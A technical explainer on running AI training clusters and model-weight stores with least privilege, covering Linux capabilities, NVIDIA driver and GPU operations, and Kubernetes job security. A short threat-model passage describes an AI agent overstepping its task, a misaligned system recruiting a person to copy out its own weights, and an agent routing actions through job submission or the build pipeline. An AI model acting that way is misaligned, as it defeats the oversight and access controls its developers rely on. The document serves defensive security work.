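# Running AI training clusters and model-weight stores without root access

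## Root, service accounts and least privilege on an AI cluster

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each person and program should have only the permissions their task requires. On the clusters where companies train and run large AI models, its main purpose is to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The rule is hard to apply there because the software that drives GPUs (the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic) and fast networks needs broad control over the machine it runs on. On Linux, which practically every such cluster runs, that control belongs to an account named root.

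### Weights and the machines that hold them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else an AI company owns. Reproducing a model requires data, algorithms and computing time, and for GPT-4 the training alone reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who copies the weights avoids all of that but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief also needs hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

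Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas research ideas sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Permissions on machines are a reasonable tool for protecting weights, though a poor one for protecting ideas, and RAND's scale of five security levels for weights relies partly on such permissions.

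A cluster consists of servers, called nodes, each with ordinary processors, several GPUs and network cards. To run a program on many nodes, a researcher submits a job instead of logging in to each one. The control plane (the services that decide what runs on the cluster and who may change it) picks the nodes, and a node agent on each, usually running as root, starts the job's processes. The agent is called kubelet in Kubernetes, a widely used control system, and slurmd in Slurm, which is common on research clusters. The model weights are kept in a weight store, which may be object storage or a shared file system.

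Training and serving need different access to that store. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly for weeks or months, across many nodes. The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that usually includes the optimizer's state, so that the run can resume after a crash. A training job therefore needs to write to the store and read back what it wrote. A serving job loads the finished model's fixed weights and answers requests. It only reads from the store, but it has to stay online for outside customers, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate it.

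Suppose a developer trains a model of 500 billion parameters on 1,000 nodes of eight GPUs each. At two bytes a parameter, the weights take up 500 × 10⁹ × 2 = 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. A checkpoint is larger because it also stores data for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Adam, a standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. In mixed-precision training, the software stores some numbers in two bytes and others in four. Each parameter then needs a two-byte working copy of the weight, a four-byte master copy and two four-byte averages, which add up to 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes, or 7 TB for the whole model. Some training software leaves out the working copy, which reduces the checkpoint to 6 TB, but the file still contains the weights in the master copy.

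What an intruder can get depends on where these bytes are stored. If the training software spreads the 7 TB evenly and keeps no duplicates, each node holds 7 GB. Real runs usually duplicate some of the state, so the share is larger. A serving node holds the entire terabyte, 125 GB on each of its eight GPUs, so an intruder with full control of one can reach the whole model. On a training node, the intruder finds only a fragment in memory, but may also find the credential the job uses to read its checkpoints, which can open all of them. RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. That advantage is limited, since a link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer the terabyte in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

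### What root can do

Every Linux process runs under a numbered user account. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks that number against the file's permissions. Root is user ID 0. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, root's processes traditionally "bypass all kernel permission checks", while other processes are fully checked.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided this power into capabilities, units that software can enable or disable separately. The manual page lists 41 of them, and a few directly affect the security of model weights. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH allows a process to read any file, whatever its permissions. CAP_SYS_PTRACE allows it to read and change the memory of other processes, including a job that has just loaded its weights. Some shared file systems refuse requests from a node's root account, but a process with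 CAP_SETUID can get around this by taking on the training job's user ID and reading files as that user. CAP_SYS_MODULE allows a process to add code to the kernel by loading modules, and that code can override any check the kernel makes.

Root's powers are divided so that an attacker who takes over a program with one or two capabilities should be able to do less harm than one who takes over a program with all of root. How well this works depends on the capability. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so much (mounting file systems, changing which devices a group of processes may use, and dozens of other operations) that *capabilities(7)* says it can plausibly be called "the new root". Kernel developers have since created narrower alternatives for parts of it, such as CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON in version 5.8, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still grants the old powers. It also covers administrative operations on many device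 drivers, which is awkward for anyone who runs GPUs.

A process can give up capabilities, and once a thread drops one from its permitted set, it can regain it only by executing a program file that is set to run as root or to grant that capability. Programs therefore commonly start as root, do the one step that needs root, and drop their remaining capabilities before running anyone else's code.

Most jobs on an AI cluster run in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and the kernel gives it a restricted view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list and often its own network. All the containers on a node share the host's kernel, unlike virtual machines, which each have their own. Root inside a container is therefore also user ID 0 to the host's kernel, unless the operator sets up a user namespace, a Linux feature that maps it to an ordinary user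 on the host. Container software normally withholds most capabilities from that root user, but a privileged container gets nearly all of them, which leaves it with little isolation from the host. Even when containers are well restricted, a flaw in the shared kernel or one of its drivers can expose every container on the node.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

The principle of least privilege is one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder gave in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975; reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Under this principle, programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder justify it first as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than as a defense against attackers. It also reduces the number of privileged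 programs that can interfere with each other, which leaves fewer programs to audit if someone later suspects misuse of a privilege.

A principal is an identity to which a system grants permissions, such as a person's login or a service account, which a program uses. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, the US standards institute's catalog of safeguards, explicitly applies least privilege to system processes as well as to people, and tells organizations to consider creating additional accounts and roles where least privilege requires them. A cluster that follows the rule therefore ends up with more accounts, each with fewer permissions. If training and serving share one account, that account needs the permissions of both, and the logs may not show which of the two read a file.

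Separation of duties usually appears alongside least privilege, which limits how much one identity can do, but it is a different rule. It keeps certain powers from being held by one person, even if that person's job arguably requires them all. According to the text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, it is meant to address the abuse of authorized privileges and make wrongdoing harder without collusion. For example, the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. An administrator whose job was to do both would need every one of those permissions, so the arrangement would satisfy least privilege, yet the same person could grant himself access to the weights and then erase the record. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related principle, separation of privilege, which they credit to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys, held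 by different people, stays secure even if one of them is dishonest.

To apply any of this to the example cluster, one needs a list of who and what acts on it. Seven identities are enough.

| Identity | What it does | Access to stored weights that the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Writes code, submits jobs, studies results | None directly, for most work |
| Training job | Adjusts the weights on 1,000 nodes | Reads and writes its own run's checkpoints |
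| Checkpoint promoter | Extracts the weights from an approved checkpoint and releases them for serving | Reads one 7 TB checkpoint, writes one 1 TB model |
| Serving job | Answers requests on a single eight-GPU node | Reads one released model |
| Node agent | Starts and stops jobs on its node | None |
| GPU management software | Installs drivers, watches the GPUs' health | None |
| Build pipeline | Turns source code into the container images that jobs run | None |

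RAND's view is that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, so the "none" in the researcher's row is less strict than it may look. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends limiting the number of people who can access weights unilaterally, on the condition that the company builds interfaces through which researchers can do their normal work. Without these interfaces, the company is likely to end up granting researchers a long list of exceptions.

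The entries at the bottom of the table are more troubling. The node agent, the GPU management software and the build pipeline don't need access to the weights. But the first two usually run as root on the machines that hold the weights in memory, and the build pipeline produces the code that the training and serving jobs run.

### Four threats, and where a non-root account helps

*Picking AI's Brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of RAND's work, reports 38 ways of attacking model weights in nine categories, including running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials. Four threats account for most of what matters in deciding who should hold root.

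An outsider who steals a credential (a password, key or token) can act as one of the seven identities. The serving job's token for the weight store is meant to read weights, so an outsider who steals it can read them without root, even though the job ran as an ordinary user. The token's permissions determine whether the thief can read one model or the entire store.

A malicious employee uses access that the company granted. Withholding root from researchers prevents them from accessing other users' files and job memory. It doesn't restrict administrators who need root for their work, so the company has to rely on separation of duties to limit what they can do.

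A compromised job is a legitimate job running hostile code, which may have come from a tampered library or through a bug in the software that handles customers' requests. A non-root account helps most in this case. The hostile code can still read whatever the job could read, including the whole model on a serving node. But it cannot load a kernel module, inspect another user's job or replace the node agent unless it first exploits a flaw in more privileged software.

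The fourth threat is an AI agent that exceeds its task. Developers give AI systems credentials so that they can write code, run experiments and operate machines. An agent may overstep by mistake, or because it pursues something that nobody asked for. Shah and colleagues propose treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, with access control and monitoring to match, and they mention that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights. A non-root account restrains an agent much as it restrains hostile code, unless the agent is allowed to submit jobs or edit the build pipeline. In that case, it can try to get a more powerful program to act on its behalf.

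### What stays privileged underneath

In each case where a non-root account helps, it does so only as long as the privileged software beneath it remains secure. An ordinary user account can have all the permissions a training job needs to read some files, use eight GPUs and exchange data with other nodes, usually by RDMA (remote direct memory access, in which network cards move data between machines' memories without involving the operating system in each transfer).

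But the job reaches its GPUs through a driver that runs inside the kernel, where user accounts no longer restrict it. A process with CAP_SYS_MODULE had to load that driver, and a process with the power to change user IDs had to start the job under its ordinary account. On most clusters, the node agent starts the job. NIST warns that when software runs with higher privileges than the people who invoke it, those people may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. The warning fits the node agent well, since it runs on all 1,000 training nodes of the example cluster and acts as root each time a researcher without root submits a job. A developer can make this privileged layer smaller and monitor it more closely, but some of it must keep powers that the job doesn't have, because the nodes still need to drive GPUs and start jobs.

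## Which operations on a GPU node need root

Most operations that need root on a GPU node happen before a job starts or after it ends. The node's startup software can handle those needed at boot. An operation that needs root during a job, however, creates pressure to give root to the job or to the researcher who submitted it. Most GPU clusters for AI use NVIDIA hardware, and the exact privilege an operation needs often depends on the driver version.

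### Below the operating system

Each server has a second, much smaller computer on its motherboard, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and keeps running while the server is off. Administrators use it to switch the power, watch the console, install firmware and choose what the server boots from. They call this out-of-band management because none of it passes through the server's operating system.

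A node's baseboard management controller (BMC) runs separately from the node's operating system, so Linux permissions don't apply to it. Someone with an administrator's login on the BMC can usually boot the node from their own image, which makes them root on that hardware even if they never had an account on the node. The reboot normally clears the weights from memory, but the intruder can then read any unencrypted local disk. If the control plane accepts the machine as an ordinary node, it may also send the machine jobs and credentials.

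Root on the node often gives control of the BMC too. Root can usually reach the BMC through a local interface without a password, and can create a BMC account that survives a reinstallation of Linux. A company that takes root away from its staff gains little if the same people share one BMC password for all 1,000 nodes. The usual protections are a separate management network, a different credential for each node, and limited roles. Monitoring software, for example, needs only the read-only role in Redfish, the standard web interface for BMCs.

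Administrators also have to update the firmware of the motherboard, GPUs, network cards and drives, perhaps a few times a year. Doing this from Linux requires root, because the update tools write directly to the hardware. *capabilities(7)* lists much of this access under CAP_SYS_RAWIO, which also lets a process open the machine's physical memory as a file, so granting it is hardly safer than granting root. Updating through the BMC does not require root on the host. Either way, the node should have no jobs on it during the update.

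### From boot to a working GPU

NVIDIA's driver is a set of kernel modules, so loading it requires CAP_SYS_MODULE. Clusters that use RDMA often load one more module, nvidia-peermem, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the server's main memory. On newer kernels, NVIDIA's open-source modules can do the same through DMA-BUF, a standard Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between devices. Modules that no job uses are best left out.

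Once the modules are loaded, an administrator can turn on the kernel setting modules_disabled. Even root then can't load or unload any module until the next reboot, so every driver change requires one. An intruder with root could still replace the running kernel through kexec, which requires CAP_SYS_BOOT, so the administrator should disable kexec as well.

Programs reach the driver through device files such as /dev/nvidia0, and creating these files requires CAP_MKNOD. The driver's user-level components call NVIDIA's helper program, nvidia-modprobe, to create them (NVIDIA, 2026, manual for driver 595.58.03). NVIDIA's installer makes the helper setuid root, so it runs as root no matter who starts it, and an ordinary job can therefore cause a root program to run. NVIDIA recommends using the Linux distribution's own mechanisms where possible, such as udev, the service that sets up device files.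 On a cluster where every node has the same hardware, a boot service can create all the files in advance, and the administrator can then remove the helper's setuid permission after testing that jobs still start.

The eight GPUs in a node exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, through switch chips called NVSwitches. A program named Fabric Manager configures these links and switches at boot and keeps monitoring them. It runs as root by default, but it doesn't have to. NVIDIA (2019), in a guide that it has revised at least until March 2025, gives the steps for running it under an ordinary account:

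1. Stop the service.
2. Give the account access to the directories that hold the service's logs, runtime information and configuration.
3. Give it access to the hardware. On H100 servers, this means a permission entry named fabric-mgmt and the device files for the GPUs and switches. On B200 and B300 servers, the switches sit behind a network-type chip, so the account needs two InfiniBand management files for each of that chip's ports and read access to a file that identifies the chip.
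4. Change the service's startup file so that it runs under the new account.

The driver recreates its permission entries each time it loads, so the administrator has to repeat the hardware step at every boot or write a udev rule that does so. Root is then needed only briefly at startup. The new account can still interrupt the GPU traffic of any job on the node, but it can't read other users' files or memory.

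Fabric-mgmt is one of several permissions in NVIDIA's driver that NVIDIA calls "capabilities", which are unrelated to Linux capabilities. According to NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities*, each one corresponds to a device file, and a process that can read the file may perform the matching operation. These permissions reduce what an administrator has to grant, but they don't restrict a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which holds all of them automatically.

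If each of the example cluster's 1,000 training nodes reboots once a month, about 33 go through this sequence every day. The startup system runs the commands automatically as root from files in the node's image, so anyone who can change those files effectively has root on the nodes.

### Maintenance between jobs

Administrators manage running GPUs with a command-line tool, nvidia-smi. Most of its queries, such as reading temperatures and memory use, don't need root. NVIDIA marks most commands that change a GPU's settings as requiring root, including those for clock speeds, power limits and error-correcting memory. These settings affect everyone who uses the GPU, and the power limit also affects the rest of the rack. They rarely need changing during a job. Persistence mode, which keeps the driver initialized while no program is using the GPU, returns to its default at each reboot, so it belongs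 in a startup script. Researchers sometimes ask for a fixed clock speed to make benchmarks comparable, and the job launcher can offer this as an option and set it before the job begins.

A GPU reset also requires root, and no program, not even a monitoring tool, can be using the GPU. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about resets. The nvidia-smi manual doesn't recommend them for production environments, warns that they may fail, and advises power cycling the node if a GPU is still unhealthy afterwards. But the Fabric Manager guide tells administrators to reset a GPU after errors that abort its jobs. A large cluster probably needs both GPU resets and, as a fallback, power cycling through the BMC.

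A small root service that accepts only a GPU's number and resets that GPU is safer than a sudo rule, which lets a particular user run a particular command as root. A sudo rule for resets should name the exact command and options. If it allows nvidia-smi with any options, the user can also choose the option that writes query results to a file, and so use root's permissions to overwrite any file.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into several smaller ones with separate memory. Turning on MIG mode requires root, and nothing can be using the GPU at the time. In NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG*, an administrator first stops two monitoring services. Once the mode is on, an account with read access to the driver's mig-config permission file can create and remove partitions without root. By default only root can read that file, which is consistent with the advice on NVIDIA's troubleshooting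 page to run these commands with sudo. Partitions can also be created in advance. AWS notes that with static MIG on its Kubernetes service, NVIDIA's allocation driver hands out existing partitions and doesn't create any. The nodes in the example can do without MIG, because the training and serving jobs both need all eight GPUs to work together, and a GPU in MIG mode loses its direct NVLink connection to the others.

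Upgrading the driver and Fabric Manager requires root and an empty node. The old driver modules have to be unloaded, which fails while any process has a GPU open. Administrators have to upgrade the two together because Fabric Manager checks the driver's version when it starts and exits if they are incompatible.

### Driver containers and node images

On Kubernetes clusters, NVIDIA's GPU Operator add-on can do much of this work. The first step, according to Red Hat's *Entitlement-free deployment of the NVIDIA GPU Operator on OpenShift*, is to create a DaemonSet, which makes Kubernetes run a copy of a pod (a group of one or more containers) on every node that has a GPU. The pod is privileged and contains NVIDIA's driver software. Since containers share the host's kernel, a driver that this pod loads serves the whole machine.

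NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* states that several of the GPU Operator's components need privileged mode and access to the host's process list and inter-process communication. NVIDIA says they need these permissions to reach the host's files and devices, load and unload kernel modules, and restart system services such as containerd, the program that runs the containers. *NVIDIA GPU operator components require root permissions*, an issue report on the US Defense Department code site repo1.dso.mil, includes the setting that gives some of these components access to the host's entire file system. One of them is MIG Manager, which copies a program onto the host and runs it there, outside its container's file system, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the Operator.

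So these containers effectively have root on the node. Anyone who can change the Operator's configuration, or start pods under its service accounts and security exemptions, can probably get root on every GPU node in the cluster. NVIDIA advises giving only cluster administrators access to the Operator's namespace, the section of Kubernetes where it runs.

The alternative is to build the driver into the node's image, the copy of the operating system that every node starts from. A build machine that holds no weights installs the driver once, and each node loads it at boot. This also works better with Secure Boot, under which a server's firmware starts only signed software and Linux distributions usually require kernel modules to be signed too. A node that compiles its own driver needs a signing key, and an intruder with root on that node could use it to sign a malicious module. If the build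 pipeline signs the driver, the node doesn't need the key.

NVIDIA gives similar advice for edge deployments (machines outside the main data center). It considers preinstalled drivers suitable for sites that need signed drivers for secure and measured boot. It considers driver containers suitable where the operating system is immutable (its files can't change after installation) or where only some nodes have accelerators. A company that builds its own images can add the driver before the files become read-only, so immutability isn't a strong reason for it to use driver containers.

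Driver containers make changes easier, and NVIDIA has been reducing the disruption they cause. Before version 26.7.0 of the Operator, even a cosmetic change to its configuration could evict running GPU jobs and empty the node. Version 26.7.0 restarts the driver pod in place if the driver's own configuration hasn't changed. Version 26.3.0 had already cut the recovery time after the loss of a driver container from minutes to seconds by reusing the modules in the kernel. However, this reuse could prevent the nvidia-peermem container from restarting, and NVIDIA's workaround was to reboot the node or force a full driver rebuild that interrupts jobs.

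A developer with 1,000 identical nodes and one long training run has little use for this flexibility and is better off building the driver into the image. The Operator supports preinstalled drivers, so the developer can still use it for its other functions. Some containers will still be privileged, because NVIDIA also lists the container toolkit, which makes GPUs available inside containers, among the components that need elevated privileges. Whoever controls the image build effectively has root on every node, but the developer can review changes in one place before they reach a node.

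### What a running job needs

An ordinary user can open the GPU device files if the permissions allow it. NVIDIA's helper creates the main ones with access for all users, but some administrators restrict them. *nvidia 610*, a configuration file for Gentoo Linux, limits access to one group and includes a warning that the group's members may be able to crash or compromise the machine. On a cluster, the software that starts a job controls which of these files the job receives.

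RDMA is more complicated because the network card reads memory on its own. The operating system normally moves data around in memory and may write it out to disk, and the card can't track these moves. The program therefore registers its buffer before a transfer. The kernel pins the buffer's pages so that they stay at the same physical addresses, and the driver gives those addresses to the card.

Linux limits how much memory each process may pin, because pinned memory is unavailable for anything else. Registering a buffer fails if it would push the process's total pinned memory over the limit, unless the process has CAP_IPC_LOCK. The kernel's default limit has been 8 MB since version 5.16, although distributions often set their own. A training process that registers 1 GB of buffers needs 128 times that default. The resulting error message typically mentions memory, and some jobs run as root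 only to avoid this error.

There are two ways to fix this without giving the job root. The node agent can raise the limit before it switches to the job's user account. This requires CAP_SYS_RESOURCE, which an agent running as root has and the job doesn't need. Alternatively, the administrator can grant the job CAP_IPC_LOCK, as many instructions for RDMA on Kubernetes suggest, but this is less reliable for jobs under ordinary accounts. When a non-root process starts a new program, it generally keeps a capability only if the capability is in its ambient set (see *capabilities(7)*), and listing the capability in a container's settings doesn't necessarily put it there.

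Raising the limit is therefore the better method, and a large finite value is better than an unlimited one. A hostile job could use either grant to tie up the node's memory, but neither lets it read another user's data. If each job has whole nodes to itself, tying up memory would mostly harm the job that did it.

The job also has to open the network cards' device files. In a version of the Operator before 26.3.3, a faulty default placed all of a node's RDMA device files in every GPU container. That exposed network interfaces that the jobs weren't supposed to have and disrupted their communication. The jobs didn't need root to get this access, because the privileged software gave it to them.

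Processes on the same node exchange data through shared memory, usually as files under /dev/shm. This needs no privilege either, but containers often start with only 64 MB of it, and training software that loads data in several processes can easily run out. Giving the container a larger private area solves the problem. Another common fix is to give it the host's shared memory, but this lets the job see the shared memory of other programs on the node, protected only by ordinary file permissions.

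### Profiling

Researchers who can run jobs under an ordinary account may still ask for root to find out why their code is slow. The request is reasonable, because a 5 percent speedup across the example training cluster's 8,000 GPUs is equivalent to adding 400 GPUs. Profilers find bottlenecks using the GPU's hardware performance counters, which record events such as memory reads and executed instructions. NVIDIA's driver can restrict these counters to administrators, in which case the profiler stops with a permission error. The quickest fix is to rerun it with sudo.

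NVIDIA introduced this restriction with Linux driver 418.43, in response to a 2018 paper. *Rendered Insecure* showed that one program can learn what another is doing on the same GPU from side effects such as changes in the performance counters. A cluster user reports on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Why profiler needs root permission?*) that an administrator refused access because a profiler might expose other users' processes and data. That concern makes sense on a shared GPU, though counters reveal patterns of activity and not the contents of memory. It is much weaker where each job has whole nodes to itself. The restriction is also common on rented hardware. A help page from the cloud provider Crusoe, *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, shows an H100 with it switched on.

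The available grants differ a lot in how much else they allow:

- **CAP_SYS_ADMIN** works with every driver version, and NVIDIA's instructions suggest it for containers when the host hasn't opened access. It is far too broad for a profiling session, though.
- **CAP_PERFMON** is enough since driver branch R565. It covers performance monitoring in general, including that of the Linux kernel, so it is narrower but still not specific to GPUs.
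- **A driver setting** opens the counters to every user on the node. Changing it means reloading the driver, so nobody can do it while GPU jobs are running, and NVIDIA plans to remove it.
- **Read access to a profiling device file**, available since R610, lets an administrator choose which users or groups may profile. One of these files covers only the program's own GPU context (its private working state on the GPU) and another covers the whole device. The permission applies to all GPUs on the node, but only to those that the user can already open.

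R610's device files are clearly the best of these, and the node agent could grant access when a job starts and withdraw it when the job ends. They are also very new. NVIDIA (2026) dates its nvidia-smi manual for version 610.43 to May 2026, while version 26.7.0 of the GPU Operator lists driver 595.91.07. A cluster that uses that driver can use only the older grants.

The company can also keep the valuable weights away from the profiler. For most models, speed depends much more on the size and arrangement of the weights than on their values, so a researcher can profile a copy of the model filled with random numbers. A few nodes without access to the weight store are enough for this, and the company can let everyone use the counters on those nodes. The results are less accurate for mixture-of-experts models, where the weights determine which parts of the model process each piece of text.

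### Which operations overlap with a job

The table lists the operations in the order a node goes through them. The frequencies are rough estimates for a cluster like the one in the example.

| Operation | Privilege | Frequency | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control power and boot through the BMC | BMC administrator account | Rare | Separate network, limited roles |
| Update firmware | Root, or a BMC account | A few times a year | Signed updates through the BMC |
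| Load GPU and network modules | CAP_SYS_MODULE | Every boot | Signed modules in the image, then no further loading |
| Create device files | CAP_MKNOD | Every boot | Boot service or udev, no setuid helper |
| Run Fabric Manager | Root by default | Always on | Separate account with access to the switches |
| Set clocks and power limits | Root | Every boot, some benchmarks | Startup script or a job option |
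| Reset a GPU | Root | After some errors | Service that performs only resets |
| Switch MIG on | Root | Rare | Leave it off |
| Create MIG partitions | Root by default | Rare | Read access to mig-config |
| Upgrade the driver | CAP_SYS_MODULE and write access to system files | Every few months | New image and a reboot |
| Open GPU device files | None, if permissions allow | Every job | Only the GPUs that the job needs |
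| Pin memory for RDMA | None up to the limit, CAP_IPC_LOCK beyond it | Every job | Higher limit, set before the job starts |
| Use shared memory | None | Every job | Larger private area |
| Read performance counters | CAP_PERFMON or CAP_SYS_ADMIN | When profiling | Read access to a profiling file (R610 and later) |

Fabric Manager runs alongside every job as a separate service, and the job never needs its privileges. While running, the job itself may need extra privilege only to pin more memory than the limit allows or to read performance counters. Privileged software can arrange both permissions in advance, so the job can run as an ordinary user.

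## Starting training and serving jobs without root

A training job can run as an ordinary user, but an ordinary user can't start a process under another account or give a container access to a GPU. On both Kubernetes and Slurm, programs running as root do this setup and give up root just before the job's own code starts. While they still have root, they must process files and settings supplied by the researcher, which an attacker could use to act with root privileges.

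### From submission to a running process on Kubernetes

The table follows one worker of the example training run, which has its own user ID, 20017.

| Step | Who acts | Root on the node |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the job | Researcher's login | No |
| Create the pods | Job controller's service account | No |
| Check each pod | API server | No |
| Choose a node | Scheduler | No |
| Mount volumes and request a container | kubelet | Yes |
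| Build the container and insert the GPUs | containerd and runc | Yes |
| Switch to the job's user ID | runc | Gives it up here |
| Open the GPUs and start training | User 20017 | No |

The researcher sends a job description to the Kubernetes API server, the control-plane service that receives every request. The server identifies the researcher from a token or certificate and checks whether they may create jobs in the chosen namespace. The researcher doesn't need an account on any node.

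A controller then creates the pods, 1,000 in the example. Before storing each pod, the API server runs admission checks, which can reject the pod or change it. Kubernetes' built-in security check rejects pods but not job descriptions, so the API server accepts a job that breaks the rules and then rejects all its pods. The researcher sees a job that never starts. An administrator can turn on warnings that appear when a researcher submits such a job.

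Admission software can also fill in the right settings when researchers don't know them. Kyverno is an add-on that checks and edits Kubernetes requests. Its *Apply PSS Restricted Profile* policy sets all the fields that the strictest security standard requires, but it doesn't remove forbidden volumes. Run:ai, NVIDIA's platform for sharing GPU clusters, has its own submission policies, and NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* advises administrators to use them to require a non-root user, fix the user ID and stop researchers from overriding it.

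The scheduler picks a node with eight free GPUs and records its choice. The kubelet on that node detects the assignment, mounts the pod's volumes and calls containerd to create the container. containerd unpacks the image and starts runc, a small program that sets up the container's restricted view of the machine. All three run as root. In its last steps, runc drops capabilities, switches to the non-root user 20017 and replaces itself with the job's program. The kubelet and containerd continue to run as root.

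Kubernetes (2026), which announces a way to run node software without root, lists flaws in this part of the sequence. One of them, CVE-2024-10220, let an attacker make the kubelet run commands as root through a type of volume that copies a Git repository. Another, CVE-2026-53488, let crafted labels in a container image make containerd run commands on the host. Running the job under a non-root user ID probably wouldn't have helped in either case, because the commands ran outside the job. A company therefore has to control which volumes and images its jobs may use, as well as which user they run as.

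### Inserting the GPUs

For years, Kubernetes has had a safer way to give a container access to GPUs than making it privileged. A device plugin on each node reports the number of GPUs to the kubelet, and a pod's specification states how many it needs. The scheduler finds a node with enough free GPUs, and the kubelet then selects specific ones and gets instructions from the plugin for making them available to the container.

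The container also needs the driver's user-level libraries, in versions that match the kernel driver. The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a standard format for describing all of this. For an NVIDIA GPU, a CDI file lists the device files, the libraries to mount and some helper programs to run while the container starts. containerd reads the file and sets up the container accordingly. NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* says CDI works better with rootless containers than NVIDIA's earlier method. *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*, also from NVIDIA, describes CDI as the GPU Operator's default, though administrators can still switch back. Switching back can weaken security, because under the earlier method's usual settings an image could get every GPU on the node by setting an environment variable, regardless of how many the pod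 had requested.

Only root should be able to write CDI files, since they determine which helper programs run during container creation. NVIDIA defines management devices for its own administrative containers. When the Operator's NRI plugin inserts these devices, only pods in the Operator's namespace may request them by default. Administrators can authorize other namespaces, but they shouldn't authorize those that hold training and serving jobs.

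Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) is Kubernetes' newer system for requesting hardware. A job describes the properties of the devices it needs, and the scheduler, instead of the kubelet, allocates specific ones. The core of DRA became stable in Kubernetes 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025). Since version 1.37, DRA drivers can handle the older kind of request without a separate device plugin (Kubernetes, 2026), so a company can switch to DRA without rewriting its jobs. Version 26.7.0 of the GPU Operator can install and manage NVIDIA's DRA driver.

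DRA doesn't reduce the root software on a node by much, because containerd and the kernel driver do the same work as before. But it can remove a job's need for a credential. Kubernetes (2026) describes how, in version 1.36, a job can read its devices' attributes from files mounted into the container instead of asking the API server. DRA also has an administrator mode that lets a monitoring pod use GPUs already assigned to a job. Kubernetes accepts such requests only in namespaces that an administrator has labeled for the purpose.

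Once the devices are in place, the training program loads NVIDIA's library and opens the GPU device files as user 20017. The kernel driver creates a private context for the program on each GPU, and the program copies its first instructions to the GPU and runs them.

### What the Restricted standard prevents

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels. Privileged has no restrictions, Baseline blocks known ways of gaining privileges, and Restricted adds the project's current advice for hardening pods. An administrator chooses a level for each namespace with a label. For Linux pods, Restricted has these rules:

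| Setting | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User | Not root, and never user ID 0 | Starting the job as root |
| Privilege escalation | Off | Getting root from a setuid program in the image |
| Capabilities | Drop all; the job may add back only the one for ports below 1024 | Holding part of root's power |
| Privileged mode | Off | Disabling most isolation at once |
| Host namespaces | Not the host's network, process list or inter-process communication | Seeing other programs' processes, shared memory and local services |
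| Volumes | Eight types, without host directories | Mounting the node's files or containerd's control socket |
| Host ports | None, or a known list | Taking over a port on the node's own address |
| Health checks and lifecycle hooks | No custom host address | Making the kubelet contact other machines |
| Seccomp (a filter on system calls) | The runtime's default or a profile on the node | Reaching kernel code that jobs rarely need |
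| AppArmor and SELinux (extra access rules in the kernel) | Default or approved profiles | Turning those rules off |
| /proc | Default masking | Reading or changing sensitive kernel data |
| Kernel settings | A short list of safe ones | Weakening security or disrupting other pods |

The volume rule would have prevented attackers from exploiting the kubelet flaw described above, because Git repository volumes aren't among the eight types it allows. The rules don't limit which images a job runs, which GPUs it requests or where it sends data.

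Many instructions for multi-node training break these rules because they involve adding CAP_IPC_LOCK for RDMA, using the host's network and sharing the host's memory area. Even Baseline forbids all three. A company that follows these instructions has to set the namespace to Privileged, which removes every protection in the table for the sake of a few exceptions.

A job usually doesn't need exceptions to Kubernetes' Baseline security standard. With a higher locked-memory limit and a private /dev/shm, it needs neither CAP_IPC_LOCK nor the host's shared memory. A network plugin can give the pod its own RDMA interface in place of the host's network. If an exception is necessary, a custom admission policy can allow that one setting and keep the other rules. Kubernetes doesn't offer a level between Baseline and Privileged because, according to its documentation, the needs above Baseline vary too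 much between applications.

### User namespaces

User namespaces are useful when an image has to run as root. The kernel adds a fixed offset to every user ID in the container. If the mapping starts at host ID 655360, container user 0 is host user 655360 and container user 1000 is host user 656360. By default each pod gets 65,536 IDs, so this pod has 655360 to 720895, and another pod might start at 720896. The kubelet never gives two pods on a node the same mapping.

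A process that escapes from this container runs as an ordinary user on the host, and its ID doesn't match the owner of any host file or of any other pod's processes. Its capabilities don't work outside the namespace either. For example, Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* says that a pod with CAP_SYS_MODULE still can't load a kernel module. A kernel flaw can bypass these protections, and Kubernetes recommends combining user namespaces with seccomp.

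Setting `hostUsers: false` on a pod turns the feature on. It became stable in version 1.36, announced in April (Kubernetes, 2026), and remains stable in version 1.37, released on August 26 (Kubernetes, 2026). In practice it needs Linux 6.3 or later. containerd also requires file systems that can translate user IDs when Linux mounts them, and either runc 1.2 or its alternative, crun 1.9.

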